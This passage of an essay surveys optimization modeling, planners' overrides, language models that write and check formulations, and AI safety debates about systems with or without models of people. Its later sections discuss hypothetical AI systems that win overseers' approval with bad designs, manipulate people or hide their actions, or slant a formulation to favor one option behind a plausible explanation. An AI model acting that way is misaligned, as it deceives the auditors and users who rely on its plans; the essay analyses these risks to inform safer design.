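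It isn't clear how much of this pattern comes from the drivers' own knowledge. Cook and colleagues point out that drivers start from a route Amazon proposes, and that how a warehouse sorts packages and loads vans can also restrict the order of stops. A program that imitates the drivers may partly be imitating Amazon's existing software. If Amazon changed how it loads vans, the zone rule could become unnecessary. *A Bi-Objective Approach to Last-Mile Delivery Routing Considering Driver Preferences* (2024) criticizes the challenge for leaving out the cost of the route, and looks for routes that balance cost against drivers' preferences.

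### Explaining recommendations and restricting overrides

People may also reject a good recommendation because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca review the experiments, including a 2016 study in which Dietvorst and colleagues found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can make small changes to its output. The aversion is stronger when outcomes are uncertain or the task seems subjective. In other experiments, though, people preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's, sometimes even when the algorithm was wrong.

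Giving planners slight control may therefore get a system into use, but the evidence on forecasts is that small adjustments tend to be useless or harmful, while large ones tend to help. A 5% limit on changes would allow only the small ones. A company that adopts such a limit needs another way for planners to report important news, such as the closure of a major customer.

Explaining the recommendations is another option, with mixed results. Zara first showed managers the revenue measure that the software was maximizing, which had no significant effect. A year later it added each manager's figure from the previous year for comparison. The share of recommendations that franchises followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to Zara's own stores. Compliance rose by 15 points among the quarter of franchise managers who had complied least, and fell by about 5 among the quarter who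 had complied most. Zara changed everyone's screen at once, so this was not a randomized test. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms*, compared an interpretable model with an uninterpretable one at a large fashion company and concluded that interpretability can lead to worse decisions. Perhaps people who think they understand a recommendation feel more confident about changing it.

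Restricting overrides works best if the company knows where they help. The car parts experiments suggest allowing them for new products and automating most of the rest. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, which uses data from a large retailer, finds that overrides improve forecasts when there is little history or much uncertainty. They can do harm when managers face pressure from stakeholders or have the wrong incentives. Managers may not be selective enough on their own. In a study reported by FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, the odds of an override were only 10% higher for a brand new part than for a five-year-old one.

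But a company that bans overrides also loses evidence about its model. If the supermarkets in Van Donselaar's study had forced managers to accept every order, nobody could have inferred the handling costs from the managers' behavior.

### Repairing the model from corrections

A third remedy is to revise the model so that planners no longer need to override it. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026) try to automate this in *TACIT*. Their system takes an optimization model, its past solutions and users' corrections, and searches for the change to the model that would explain the corrections.

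Their small example is a plant that makes x motors and assembles y machines:

```
maximize     2x + 5y
subject to   2x + 3y ≤ 10    (production capacity)
              x + y ≤ 4      (handling)
              x, y whole numbers, 0 or more
```

The solver recommends three machines and no motors. The user changes this to two of each because every machine needs a motor, a constraint the modeler forgot to include. Many other repairs to the model would also make the user's plan optimal. The table gives two of them and the plan each repair would produce if capacity rose to 15 and handling to 6.

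| Repair | Plan now | Plan after the expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Each machine needs a motor, x ≥ y | 2 motors, 2 machines | 3 motors, 3 machines |
| At most two machines, y ≤ 2 | 2 motors, 2 machines | 4 motors, 2 machines |
| A machine earns 3.5 instead of 5 | 2 motors, 2 machines | No motors, 5 machines |

To choose among such repairs, TACIT combines optimization with a language model's general knowledge, such as the fact that machines contain motors. It works in two directions. In one, an optimization program looks for an inequality that every corrected plan satisfies and some of the optimization model's plans violate. The inequality may have untidy coefficients, as in 0.98x₁ + 1.03x₂ − 1.01y₁ ≤ 0.97. The language model then proposes a cleaner version, such as x₁ + x₂ − y₁ ≤ 1, and extends it to similar variables.

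In the other direction, the language model first proposes a structure, and optimization then fits the numbers. For a delivery company whose dispatchers keep shortening long routes, it might propose a zero-one variable for each route that exceeds some length, with a penalty in the objective. Either way, the system keeps a repair only if, under the repaired formulation, more of the users' plans are optimal or nearly optimal and score better than the plans they replaced.

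Bouscary and colleagues tested TACIT on 38 faulty models, with 128 past cases for each. They counted a repair as successful only if it gave feasible, near-optimal plans in all 256 new cases. With GPT-5.6-sol as the language model, TACIT succeeded in 64.2% of runs and repaired 78.9% of the models in at least one of five runs. Without the optimization steps, the same language model succeeded in 46.8% of runs and repaired 60.5% of the models at least once. Older methods that learn a formula for how users change solutions never succeeded.

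The researchers generated the corrections in this test by solving a correct model hidden from the system, rather than collecting them from people, so every correction was informative. They assume that users depart from a recommendation only when they have something strictly better. When they allowed corrections to be up to 5% worse than optimal, the success rate fell by 4.8 percentage points. That allowance covers plans that fall slightly short on the right objective, but Zara's managers were pursuing a different one. A system that learned from their price cuts might well have added the old rule about leftover stock to the model.

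TACIT saves users time by not asking them questions. But in the example, the note "no motors" would have ruled out both wrong repairs. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments. None of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

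## Handing formulation to language models

TACIT and similar tools start from a model that somebody has already written. Language models can also write the first version. The workshop's owner could describe the tables, the stools and the available hours in a paragraph, and a language model would turn that paragraph into a program that calls a solver.

### From a description to a program

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Language Models as Optimization Modeling Agents*, describe a typical system, which works in a loop:

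1. The language model reads the description and lists the sets, the known numbers, the decision variables, the objective and the constraints.
2. It writes these as a formulation and translates the formulation into code, usually in Python.
3. An ordinary program runs the code, which calls the solver.
4. The language model reads the solution or the error message and revises its work. It repeats this until it submits an answer or runs out of attempts.

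Luo and colleagues built two versions. OptiCycle writes code directly, while OptiState first writes the formulation in a file that the language model can edit. They tested both with 11 open models from the Qwen family on 2,634 problems from nine benchmarks. With Qwen3.5-9B, a single attempt without revision averaged 46.5%, OptiCycle 65.2% and OptiState 67.5%. The best average, 73.3%, came from OptiState with the larger Qwen3.5-27B. The written formulation helped some models and slightly hurt others. On the two models where they made the comparison, both versions also beat six earlier workflows, including some that divide the work among specialized roles. Most of the gain seems to come from letting a language model run its code and try again.

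The solver is essential to this loop. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, gave GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 steadily larger problems of ten standard types, such as packing and routing. The language models' accuracy fell steeply with size when they worked out the answers in text, but stayed high or fell only slightly when they wrote code for a solver. With a solver doing the computation, the main remaining difficulty was writing the constraints correctly.

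### Scores on textbook problems

Early research on this task centered on NL4Opt, a 2022 competition with short word problems, most of them linear programs with two variables. OptiMUS, which Madeleine Udell and two colleagues introduced in 2023, used GPT-4 in separate roles to formulate, program and evaluate. According to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, OptiMUS beat ordinary prompting by more than 40 percentage points on a set of longer problems. The ORLM project instead trained small open models on thousands of artificial examples and released IndustryOR, a benchmark of 100 problems from areas such as supply chains and scheduling.

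*ORPilot*, from May 2026, gives scores for these systems and its own:

| System | Language model | NL4Opt | IndustryOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORLM | Llama 3 8B, with extra training | 85.7% | 38% |
| OptiMUS-0.3 | GPT-4o | 86.6% | 37% |
| ORPilot | GPT-4o | 71.0% | 46% |
| ORPilot | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 76.6% | 74% |
| ORPilot | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 75% |

Replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same system added 29 points on IndustryOR. Stronger language models have appeared since, so 75% is probably not the limit. Language models now usually solve the kind of short exercise that Orlikowski and Dhar's three beginners failed every time.

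Oddly, though, Sonnet scores slightly lower on NL4Opt than on the harder benchmark, and far lower than older systems did, one of which reached 97.3%. ORPilot's developer attributes this to the artificial style of the problems, but errors in the answer keys may also contribute. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports error rates of 15% to 54% in benchmark annotations, with the highest in IndustryOR. If 54% of IndustryOR's answers were wrong, a system that solved every problem correctly would score 46%. A score of 75% would then be possible only if somebody had corrected the key, many of the errors left the answer unchanged, or the system made the same mistakes as the key.

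Some researchers correct the answer keys before using them, so two papers that report scores on "IndustryOR" may have used different answers. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, compared NL4Opt's official formulations with its official answers and found that they did not match on 18 of 207 problems, whether or not the variables had to be whole numbers.

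### When the numbers are in raw tables

Textbook problems supply every number in usable form, but the practitioners Lawless and colleagues interviewed complained most about data. In *NLData2Opt* (October 2026), Liu, Atarashi and colleagues rewrote 1,126 textbook problems to include some of the work of preparing data. They moved the numbers into separate tables and added irrelevant columns with similar names. In some versions the language model has to calculate a number from other data, and in others it has to forecast one from past values. In the workshop example, a table might replace a stool's profit of 20 with its price and the costs of its wood and labor, and include last year's price as an irrelevant column.

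The score is 1 minus the relative error in the optimal value, or 0 if the error exceeds 100% or the code doesn't run. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest language model in the test overall, had these average scores on problems from three sources:

| Where the numbers are | NLP4LP | Mamo, easy | Mamo, complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| In tables | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| In tables, some to be calculated | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
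| The same, with irrelevant columns | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| In tables, several to be forecast | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| The same, with irrelevant columns | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.38 |

These scores are not accuracy rates, since a wrong model can still score high. The workshop's first model, with its 60 stools, would score 0.94 because its profit of 1,800 is only 6% above the correct 1,700.

Some of the decline has little to do with data. The language models had to write in AMPL, in one attempt and without seeing error messages. Many programs failed because they used undeclared names, a mistake that the loop described above would often repair. Others failed because of reasoning errors, such as writing a separate false constraint for each component when several components had to be added up to a total. Overall, 42% of the programs in the version with calculated numbers compiled, but only 8% gave the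 exact optimum.

ORPilot keeps the data out of the language model's prompt. It lists the tables the user needs to supply, then writes a script to calculate whatever is missing, such as distances from coordinates or monthly demand from a list of orders. Its developer tried it on three large logistics problems, one with 9.7 million variables, and all three generated programs ran without errors. But the data were synthetic and already in clean tables, and the only number the script had to calculate was a big-M constant. The tests therefore left out the undocumented records and old systems that had taken up so much of the practitioners' time.

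### When the request is incomplete

ORPilot also interviews the user before it builds anything. It asks one question at a time, then summarizes the objective, decisions, constraints and data for the user to correct. In one of the logistics tests, it assumed that storage limits and costs varied from month to month and that the warehouses started with stock. The user corrected both assumptions at the summary stage.

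*Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, September 2026) measured how well language models ask such questions. Its benchmark, OR-Clarify, starts from complete descriptions of 100 tasks. The researchers left the setting and the numbers visible but hid about half of the other facts that could change the formulation, 178 in all. One request might omit whether a courier has to return to the depot, and another whether a factory can deliver late. A second language model, given the hidden facts, plays the user and answers only the question it receives.

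The best off-the-shelf model, Claude Opus 4.8, uncovered all the important hidden facts in 58.3% of runs, asking three or four questions per run. It also made an average of 0.42 silent assumptions about hidden facts per run. Treating a route as a round trip without asking would count as one.

Better procedures helped. DeepSeek V4 Pro uncovered all the important facts in 47.2% of runs with basic instructions and in 58.3% with a version of ORPilot's interview. Ge and colleagues' method, InterOPT, keeps a list of unresolved gaps and ties each question to one of them. With multiple-choice questions, it raised DeepSeek's result from 50.6% to 67.5% but asked roughly ten questions instead of two or three. With open questions, InterOPT reached only 53.8%. In 203 of those 500 runs, the language model signaled too soon that it was ready to build the optimization model.

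A user may also leave out numbers. *SAILOR* (Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández, 2026), also from September, has the language model guess the missing numbers and write a complete program. The system then finds each number in the code that does not appear in the description. It varies these numbers and solves again to see which ones affect the result most, then asks the user about those. It replaces the guesses in the code with the user's answers.

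Sadeghi and colleagues tested this on 1,723 problems from seven benchmarks, with GPT-5.3-Codex writing the programs. The final program gave the correct optimal value in 27.0% to 87.6% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with 5.6% to 34.2% when the system kept its guesses and asked nothing. On average, the system asked between 1.4 and 5.7 questions.

SAILOR can request correct values only for numbers that are already in its program. If the language model includes a sales limit for stools with a placeholder value of 100, the system can request the correct figure, but it can't do so if the model omits the limit.

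Both studies made the user's part easy. SAILOR's simulated user always gives the exact figure, even in reply to a yes-or-no question. OR-Clarify's user knows every hidden fact because the original task included them all. But the workshop's owner, when asked about stools, might answer "as many as we can make", and only the clerk would know that this was wrong.

### Programs that run but solve the wrong problem

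A language model that doesn't ask about a missing fact usually still produces a program that runs. Most of ORPilot's failures on the three benchmarks in its paper were wrong optimal values that never triggered a retry, because the solver reported nothing wrong. These are silent formulation errors, like the workshop's missing sales limit.

The gap can be very large. Lian and colleagues measured it in 2026 while developing ReLoop, a system that checks machine-written models. Their benchmark has 190 retail problems in which several constraints interact, with answers checked by hand. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* reports these results:

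| Language model | Solver finds a feasible plan | Formulation is correct |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus | 72.1% | 22.6% |

Almost all the plans that DeepSeek's programs returned came from incorrect formulations. ReLoop's checks raised Claude Opus's accuracy from 22.6% to 31.1%. These language models are no longer the newest, and the test problems are deliberately intricate, so the gap between returning a plan and formulating the problem correctly may be much smaller for a current model on an ordinary request. The survey lists missing or incorrect constraints as the most common formulation errors, especially when the constraint is common knowledge in the trade.

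Comparing the optimal value with an answer key misses some silent errors too. Suppose the shops would take 70 stools. The solution to a model without the sales limit would still be 60, and its optimal value would match the answer key. The omission would cost money only if demand fell below 60. Li and Hai inserted eight kinds of errors into correct models, and 23.8% of the faulty models still gave the right optimal value.

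One remedy is to have language models check the work. *Opt-Verifier* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to translate the finished formulation back into words and another to compare the result with the original description. A second pair does the same for the solution. In the paper's example, the task is to send as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs. The language model omits the constraint that the water entering each intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it, because the description leaves this unstated. Once the model identifies the task as a "maximum flow problem", it adds this standard constraint. With GPT-4o-mini, the method averaged 64.3% over five benchmarks, compared with 50.6% for OptiMUS.

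Checkers of this kind also reject correct models. In a test by Li and Hai, DeepSeek-V4-flash detected 91.7% of 132 altered models but also rejected 20.0% of 60 correct ones. Taking a majority of five verdicts reduced the rate of false rejections to 11.7%. Most false rejections were on the grounds that the variables should be whole numbers, which the reference models did not require. A false rejection can do harm if the system then "repairs" the correct model. ORPilot's developer tried adding a similar checker and found in early experiments that it caused more problems than it prevented.

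### Testing a formulation without knowing the answer

Li and Hai wanted tests that never reject a correct model. Their method relies on the role the description gives each number, such as a limit, a requirement or a cost, because that role determines how the optimum can respond when the number changes.

Suppose a language model writes the workshop's machine limit the wrong way round:

```
maximize     30x + 20y
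subject to   2x + y ≥ 100    (should be ≤)
              x + y ≤ 80
              y ≤ 40
```

The solver recommends 80 tables and no stools, for a profit of 2,400. One way to test the formulation is to raise the machine hours from 100 to 200 and solve again. The model becomes infeasible, because even 80 tables use only 160 hours. But every plan that fits into 100 machine hours also fits into 200, so adding hours can't make the problem impossible. This proves that the formulation is wrong, without anyone needing to know the correct profit. In Li and Hai's example, raising a budget from 200 to 401 worsened the optimum from 3,540 to 3,890.

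Another test swaps the data of two similar items. Swapping all the numbers between tables and stools only changes their names, so the best profit should stay the same. If the code mistakenly multiplies a table's machine time by ten, the best profit, ignoring the sales limit, is about 1,611 before the swap and 1,500 after it, which exposes the error. The first test would miss this error because extra machine hours still raise profit, as they should.

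ReLoop's test accepts weaker evidence. It changes a limit drastically and flags a possible missing constraint if the optimal value moves by less than 5%. Suppose shops would take up to 30 benches, but benches earn so little that the best plan includes none. Cutting that limit to almost zero doesn't change the optimal value, so ReLoop flags the model even though it is correct.

On 326 correct models, Li and Hai's tests raised no false alarms, while their reimplementation of ReLoop's rule flagged 54.9%. Their tests also detected 56.1% of the core formulation errors they had inserted (the first five rows below). That figure assumes the tester has a reference description of the model's structure, including which constraints should exist, but a company with a new problem usually has no such description.

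| Inserted error | Detected with a reference | Detected without one |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing instead of minimizing, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| A constraint reversed | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| A term missing from the objective | 44.2% | 19.9% |
| A constraint left out | 42.9% | 0% |
| The limits of two constraints exchanged | 41.4% | 16.5% |
| One number multiplied by ten | 38.8% | 38.5% |

Across all 11 kinds of change that Li and Hai made, detection fell from 44.5% with a reference to 29.2% without one. These include harmless changes such as doubling the whole objective, which doesn't alter the best plan and can't be detected by any test of this kind.

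Without a reference, the tests never caught a missing constraint. If the workshop's model leaves out the sales limit, it still correctly describes a workshop that can sell every stool it makes. It responds correctly to more machine hours, fewer finishing hours or a higher price, so it passes every test. With a reference that includes the constraint, the tester can set a limit to a value that should make the problem impossible and check whether the solver still finds a plan.

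Li and Hai's system rejects a model that leaves out a number extracted from the description. If the owner had written "shops take at most 40 stools", this simple check could catch a model without that limit, but it can't help if the owner never mentioned the shops.

Avoiding false alarms also depends on reading the description correctly. When a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, extracted the numbers and their roles, the tests flagged 155 of 562 NL4Opt formulations that had given the right value. About 23% of these flags identified real faults that checking against the answer key had missed. The rest came from misreadings, such as labeling the hours per table as a limit. Skipping tests when the formulation contradicted the label cut the false alarms to 13 but left more faulty formulations undetected.

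### Whether the bottleneck is dissolving or moving

Some companies already use language models for part of this work. Microsoft's OptiGuide answers planners' questions about a supply chain with 93% accuracy, according to *Large Language Models as Optimizers*. But it works on an existing optimization model, so it is weak evidence that language models can build one. The survey also cites a 120-fold increase in routing speed with NVIDIA's cuOpt, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of a formulation. The benchmarks compare language models with an answer key, not with how an experienced modeler would have handled the same incomplete request. A fair comparison would give a language model and an experienced modeler the same client and the same week to work, then track what happened to their plans.

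The bottleneck may be disappearing as language models improve. ORPilot gained 29 points on IndustryOR from a better language model alone. When Li and Hai replaced Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-V4-flash, the share of NL4Opt problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts rose from 50.6% to 87.7%. Sadeghi and colleagues likewise conclude that translation limits their system more than elicitation does. Replacing GPT-5.3-Codex with GPT-4o-mini lowered scores by 28 to 55 points on the three benchmarks they report, while dropping their method for choosing the most important question changed the average score by only 0.3 points.

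But that comparison is about the order of the questions. Asking no questions lowered scores by 71, 44 and 49 points on the three benchmarks, while using the weaker language model lowered them by 43, 28 and 55. So even with a user who always knew the answer, getting the missing numbers mattered about as much as translating well.

The other reading is that the difficulty has moved to elicitation and checking, which fits the results on OR-Clarify and the missing constraints that no test could find. But translation is still unreliable on complicated problems. SAILOR's language model got only 46.0% of one set of complex linear programs right, even with every number in the description. Practitioners were also already struggling with elicitation and data when they wrote every constraint by hand. Language models have made translation much easier for simple problems, so these older difficulties are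 now a larger share of the work.

Better language models should ask better questions. Most businesses can't sell unlimited stock, so a capable model could learn to ask any manufacturer about demand. But the clerk would still have to supply the figure of 40 and mention that shops might buy matching sets.

Language models could also make the clerk easier to consult, because people often notice a missing requirement only when they see a draft plan, and a model can produce one in minutes. The simulated users in OR-Clarify and SAILOR could not notice omissions this way, because they answered questions without ever seeing a plan.

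## What the record implies for solvers that know nothing of people

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they bring a great deal of information about people to formulating a problem. Some AI safety researchers would prefer powerful systems without this information. Experience with ordinary solvers suggests what such systems could do and what work they would leave to others.

### The case for avoiding human models

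The main argument in *Thoughts on Human Models* concerns a city that asks an AI system, far more capable than any solver, to design its mass transit. The planners first test the system on invented cities, and its designs look reasonable and come with supporting evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the system had no model of human approval. A system with such a model may produce designs that appeal to the planners without being good, and the planners have only their own judgment to check the designs.

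Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that half of a system's designs are good and planners approve all of those. If they also approve one in ten of the bad designs, an approved design has a 91% chance of being good. If they instead approve six in ten of the bad designs because the system has learned what they like, the chance falls to about 63%.

Kumar and Garrabrant call the missing safeguard an independent audit. They compare a system with a human model to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. Leaving out human models doesn't entirely remove the problem, because engineers who adjust a system until none of its designs look odd are also selecting for designs whose flaws they miss. But that selection happens only when the engineers revise the system, whereas a human model can influence every step of the search.

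Their second argument concerns mistakes in building the system. If somebody typed `minimize` instead of `maximize` in the workshop's model, the solver would return a plan to make nothing, and the owner would lose at most a week. Reversing an objective that refers to human preferences could do far more harm. A small accident of this kind happened at OpenAI in 2019, when researchers changed their code and accidentally reversed the sign of a reward based on people's ratings. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the language model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

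Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with a good psychological model of people could more easily manipulate them or hide what it was doing. And if a system cared about people's values, others could threaten those values to control it.

Under STEM AI, a training plan proposed in 2020, developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else.

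### Objections and replies

Kumar and Garrabrant concede several difficulties besides the need for someone to specify the tasks. A system might master theorem proving or atom-by-atom manufacturing without anyone knowing how to turn that into a better future. Transit systems serve people, so it is hard to describe a transit task without describing people. Even an abstract puzzle contains traces of whoever set it. Modeling people may also be the best way to do many tasks.

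DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah doubts that systems that know nothing about people could be useful enough. He argued in 2019 that picking out the right behavior from everything a system could do takes a lot of information about what people want. In his view, the most useful systems will have the most of this information, and a system with enough of it understands people well.

*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) records a conversation about the two men's disagreement. Shah's main safety objection is that a ban on human models would rule out much useful oversight. He argues that people can make a system safer by overseeing how it reasons as well as checking its answers, but that a system that learns from such feedback also learns about its overseers. He also thinks that a system without human models might be fairly safe when somewhat smarter than people, but that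 a vastly smarter one could quickly learn about them if it had a reason to.

Garrabrant replied that the two approaches carry different kinds of risk, so researchers should work on both, and that far fewer were working on systems without human models. He thought inspectors might learn to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but he had no hope that they could tell legitimate reasoning about people from attempts to manipulate them. He also did not want to rely forever on systems without human models.

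Shah accepts part of the case. He would steer AI toward tasks such as physics and engineering and away from tasks such as sales and marketing. A production plan involves both kinds of task, since the workshop's machine hours come from engineering and its limit of 40 stools comes from sales.

### Which parts of formulation need knowledge of people

The practitioners' accounts and the modeling experiments suggest dividing formulation work into four kinds. Nobody has measured how many hours modelers spend on each kind, and the judgments in the table are inferred from the evidence on each task.

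| Kind of work | Examples | Could a stronger human-blind solver remove it? | Does it need knowledge of people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving the solver | Breaking symmetry, splitting up a model that runs for 24 hours | Mostly | No |
| Transcribing | Turning "only with a compatible booster" into Z1 ≤ Z2 | No | Some, to understand what the speaker meant |
| Estimating data | Machine times, travel times, next week's demand | No | For demand, but not for machine times |
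| Settling purposes and limits | When schools start, how many stools shops will take | No | Yes, nearly always |

The boundaries are not sharp. A modeler chooses the constant in a big-M constraint to suit the solver, but needs to know how much the trucks can carry. Transcribing a rule requires little knowledge of people when somebody has already stated it precisely, and much more when a client says that a schedule should be "fair".

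Data can also reveal a lot about people to a solver that starts with no model of them. A staffing problem may include wages, home addresses and requests for days off. Today's solvers don't infer anything about people from such data, but a much more capable system might. Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, suggests starting the system from the same stored state for every task, so that it cannot accumulate what it learns from one task to the next. The system would still have access to the information in each task.

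### What a much faster solver would save

Experience with ordinary solvers partly addresses Shah's doubt about usefulness. Boston's routing algorithm had no model of parents or drivers, yet it helped the district cut its bus fleet. By analogy, a far more powerful solver that knows nothing of people could also be very useful. But district staff could tell the algorithm's developers what the buses had to do, so its success doesn't show that such a solver would be useful without those people.

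The time a faster solver would save depends on how much of a project consists of solving. With p as that share and k as the number of times faster the new solver is, the whole project speeds up by:

```
speedup = 1 / (1 − p + p/k)
```

If solving takes 10% of a project's time, a solver ten times as fast makes the whole project about 1.10 times as fast. A solver that took no time at all would make it 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as fast, so a ten-week project would still take nine weeks.

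The 10% is an assumption, since no study has measured the solver's share of project time. That share should also include any modeling work that a better solver would make unnecessary, such as splitting up a slow model. If running the solver and working around its limits together take 30% of a project, a better solver can make the project at most 1.43 times as fast.

The calculation also assumes that the team builds the same model as before, but with a better solver the team could build a more faithful one. The practitioner who dropped constraints to get any usable plan could put them back. A better solver can also make new questions practical, such as what different school start times would cost Boston. For projects like these, the time saved is a poor measure of the solver's value.

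A more faithful model usually needs more information. A powerful solver might handle every combination of demand for ten products, but someone would still have to judge how likely each combination is. Better solvers could therefore increase the work of estimating data and deciding limits, even as they reduce the work of adapting models to suit the solver.

### Optimizing an incomplete model more thoroughly

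A stronger solver can also make an omission more costly. The table compares the profit in the workshop's first model with what the workshop would actually earn when shops take only 40 stools, starting from a plan of 50 tables and ending at the model's optimum.

| Tables | Stools | Profit in the model | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 20 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| 30 | 40 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
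| 25 | 50 | 1,750 | 1,550 |
| 20 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,400 |

Up to 40 stools, a plan that is better in the model is also better in reality, but beyond that every improvement in the model makes the real result worse. A solver that stopped at 50 tables would have earned the workshop 100 more than one that found the model's optimum.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the same danger in AI agents. They warn that a small ambiguity in people's safety instructions can grow into serious harm when an agent can use a lot of computing power to plan. They compare this to loopholes in tax and other laws, which people work hard to find when they benefit from following the letter of the law rather than its spirit.

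But weak optimization does not protect against errors in the model. A poor search might have stopped at 80 stools and no tables, which would earn 1,600 in the model but only 800 in reality. Today's solvers already find the exact optimum for a model this small, so a stronger solver would make no difference. Stronger solvers are therefore dangerous mainly in problems that current solvers cannot finish, and in open-ended design, where a stronger system could find options that nobody thought to rule out.

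Thorough optimization can also expose an omission. Dantzig noticed the missing limit on salt because the solver's plan included 200 bouillon cubes. A less thorough search might have produced a plan with five, and he might have eaten them without noticing the omission. This helps only if someone inspects the plan before carrying it out and can recognize what is wrong.

### When a language model writes the formulation

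If a language model writes the formulation and a solver that knows nothing of people solves it, the system's model of people is in the language model rather than the solver. Drexler proposed a similar arrangement for engineering design. One component would discuss requirements with users in words and sketches. A "specification generator" would turn the requirements into a formal physical description, and separate components would search for designs and test them. The components that communicate with people would play no part in the engineering.

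Whether this keeps the benefit of an independent audit depends on what people audit. The answers below are inferences from how optimization works, because no experiment has compared a divided system with a combined one.

People can still check the solving step as well as before. For a linear program, anyone can use the shadow prices to confirm that a plan is optimal, whatever system produced it. The solver also has no information about which plans people find attractive, so it can't favor a bad plan because it looks good.

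The language model can still influence the plan by choosing the formulation. The contractor who needed ten parts should buy them separately if at most three prices may rise, but accept the fixed offer if up to six may. A language model that had learned to favor the fixed offer could set the limit at six and give a reasonable explanation. The solver would then correctly find the best plan for that formulation, so using a solver that knows nothing of people would not protect the contractor from the model's bias.

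Auditors would therefore have to examine the formulation as carefully as a plan from a system that models people. A formulation is often much shorter than the reasoning needed to justify a plan directly, which would make their job easier. But missing constraints are hard to notice, and the tests for machine-written models never detected one without a reference description.

If developers train the language model by rewarding it when users accept the resulting plan, they encourage it to write formulations whose plans look good. Rewarding it for discovering facts that users left out would encourage this less. Researchers could measure the difference by planting flaws in plans from both kinds of system and counting how many the auditors find.

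The audit can also fail without any such pressure. A plan for 60 stools looks fine to almost everyone, though no system designed it to deceive them. When the same person formulates the problem and checks the plan, anything that person has forgotten is missing from both the formulation and the check. An audit is more useful if the checker knows things that the formulator doesn't, as the sales clerk did.

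### Why mathematics is different

Formal mathematics needs far fewer facts from people. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote it with Anthropic's language model Claude in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two short files state the whole claim, and the other 175,185 contain the rest of the proof.

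The formulation was also ready before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll had published a formal statement of the hypothesis 16 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), as part of a project for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how volunteers confirmed the result within about a day. Experts had already vetted the statement. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly this statement, and several checking programs then validated the proof.

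A delivery company's formulation depends on this week's orders, which streets its drivers avoid and how late its customers will accept a parcel, and it may be different next month. Nobody outside the company has spent years agreeing on the right version, as mathematicians have for some of their problems. A system's success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it could plan deliveries without help.

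Claude knows something about people because it learned from human text. People could still trust the proof because they could check it without relying on the system that wrote it. This suggests that for some tasks, the form of the answer can let people check it independently, whatever the system knows about people. Unfortunately, these tasks are also the ones with clear specifications.

Even in mathematics, the specification can be wrong. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines a tool that formally proves a weaker statement than the mathematician had in mind. The mathematician then has to define the task better, just as the workshop's owner has to add the sales limit.

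### What a solver can report without a human model

A solver that knows nothing about people can still help with the parts of formulation that depend on them. The manufacturer's planners discovered which rules they were willing to change with the help of reports on conflicting rules, the calculated value of relaxing each limit, and alternative plans. The solver produced all three without any information about the planners.

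A stronger solver could do more to help find missing limits. Suppose it takes the workshop's first plan, 20 tables and 60 stools, and tests what would happen if the workshop could sell only half as many tables, or only half as many stools. A limit of 10 tables lowers the best profit from 1,800 to 1,700, while a limit of 30 stools lowers it to 1,650. Because the stool limit lowers profit more, the solver could prompt the owner to check first whether shops will take 60 stools. That check reveals the missing limit, and the solver can identify it with a simple calculation.

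The method works only for quantities in the model. It could not discover that shops would buy more stools in matching sets, because the model has no variable for a set. In a model with millions of variables, it would also produce far too many questions. Some knowledge of people and their trade would help a system decide which to ask, but the answers would still have to come from someone such as the clerk.

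Drexler wanted his design system to flag user requirements that were ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to meet. A solver can identify inconsistent and impossible requirements from the mathematics alone. Recognizing an ambiguity usually requires knowing what else the person might have meant, so that task belongs in the part of the system that has a model of people.

### Scientist AI and knowledge without goals

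A different proposal, Scientist AI by Bengio and colleagues, would keep the knowledge of people but remove the system's goals. The system would develop theories to explain its observations and estimate how likely events are, but would not act to bring anything about. The researchers would train it to explain human behavior without imitating it, and they argue that a system can model agents without being an agent itself.

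Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, describe how the nonprofit LawZero is trying to build it. One component, the generator, proposes hypotheses and arguments. Another, the estimator, judges how probable they are. Two features of the training aim to keep the estimator neutral:

- **Contextualization.** The developers rewrite the training data to record who said what. If the workshop's owner says that shops will take "as many as we can make", the system would treat this as something the owner said, which may or may not be true.
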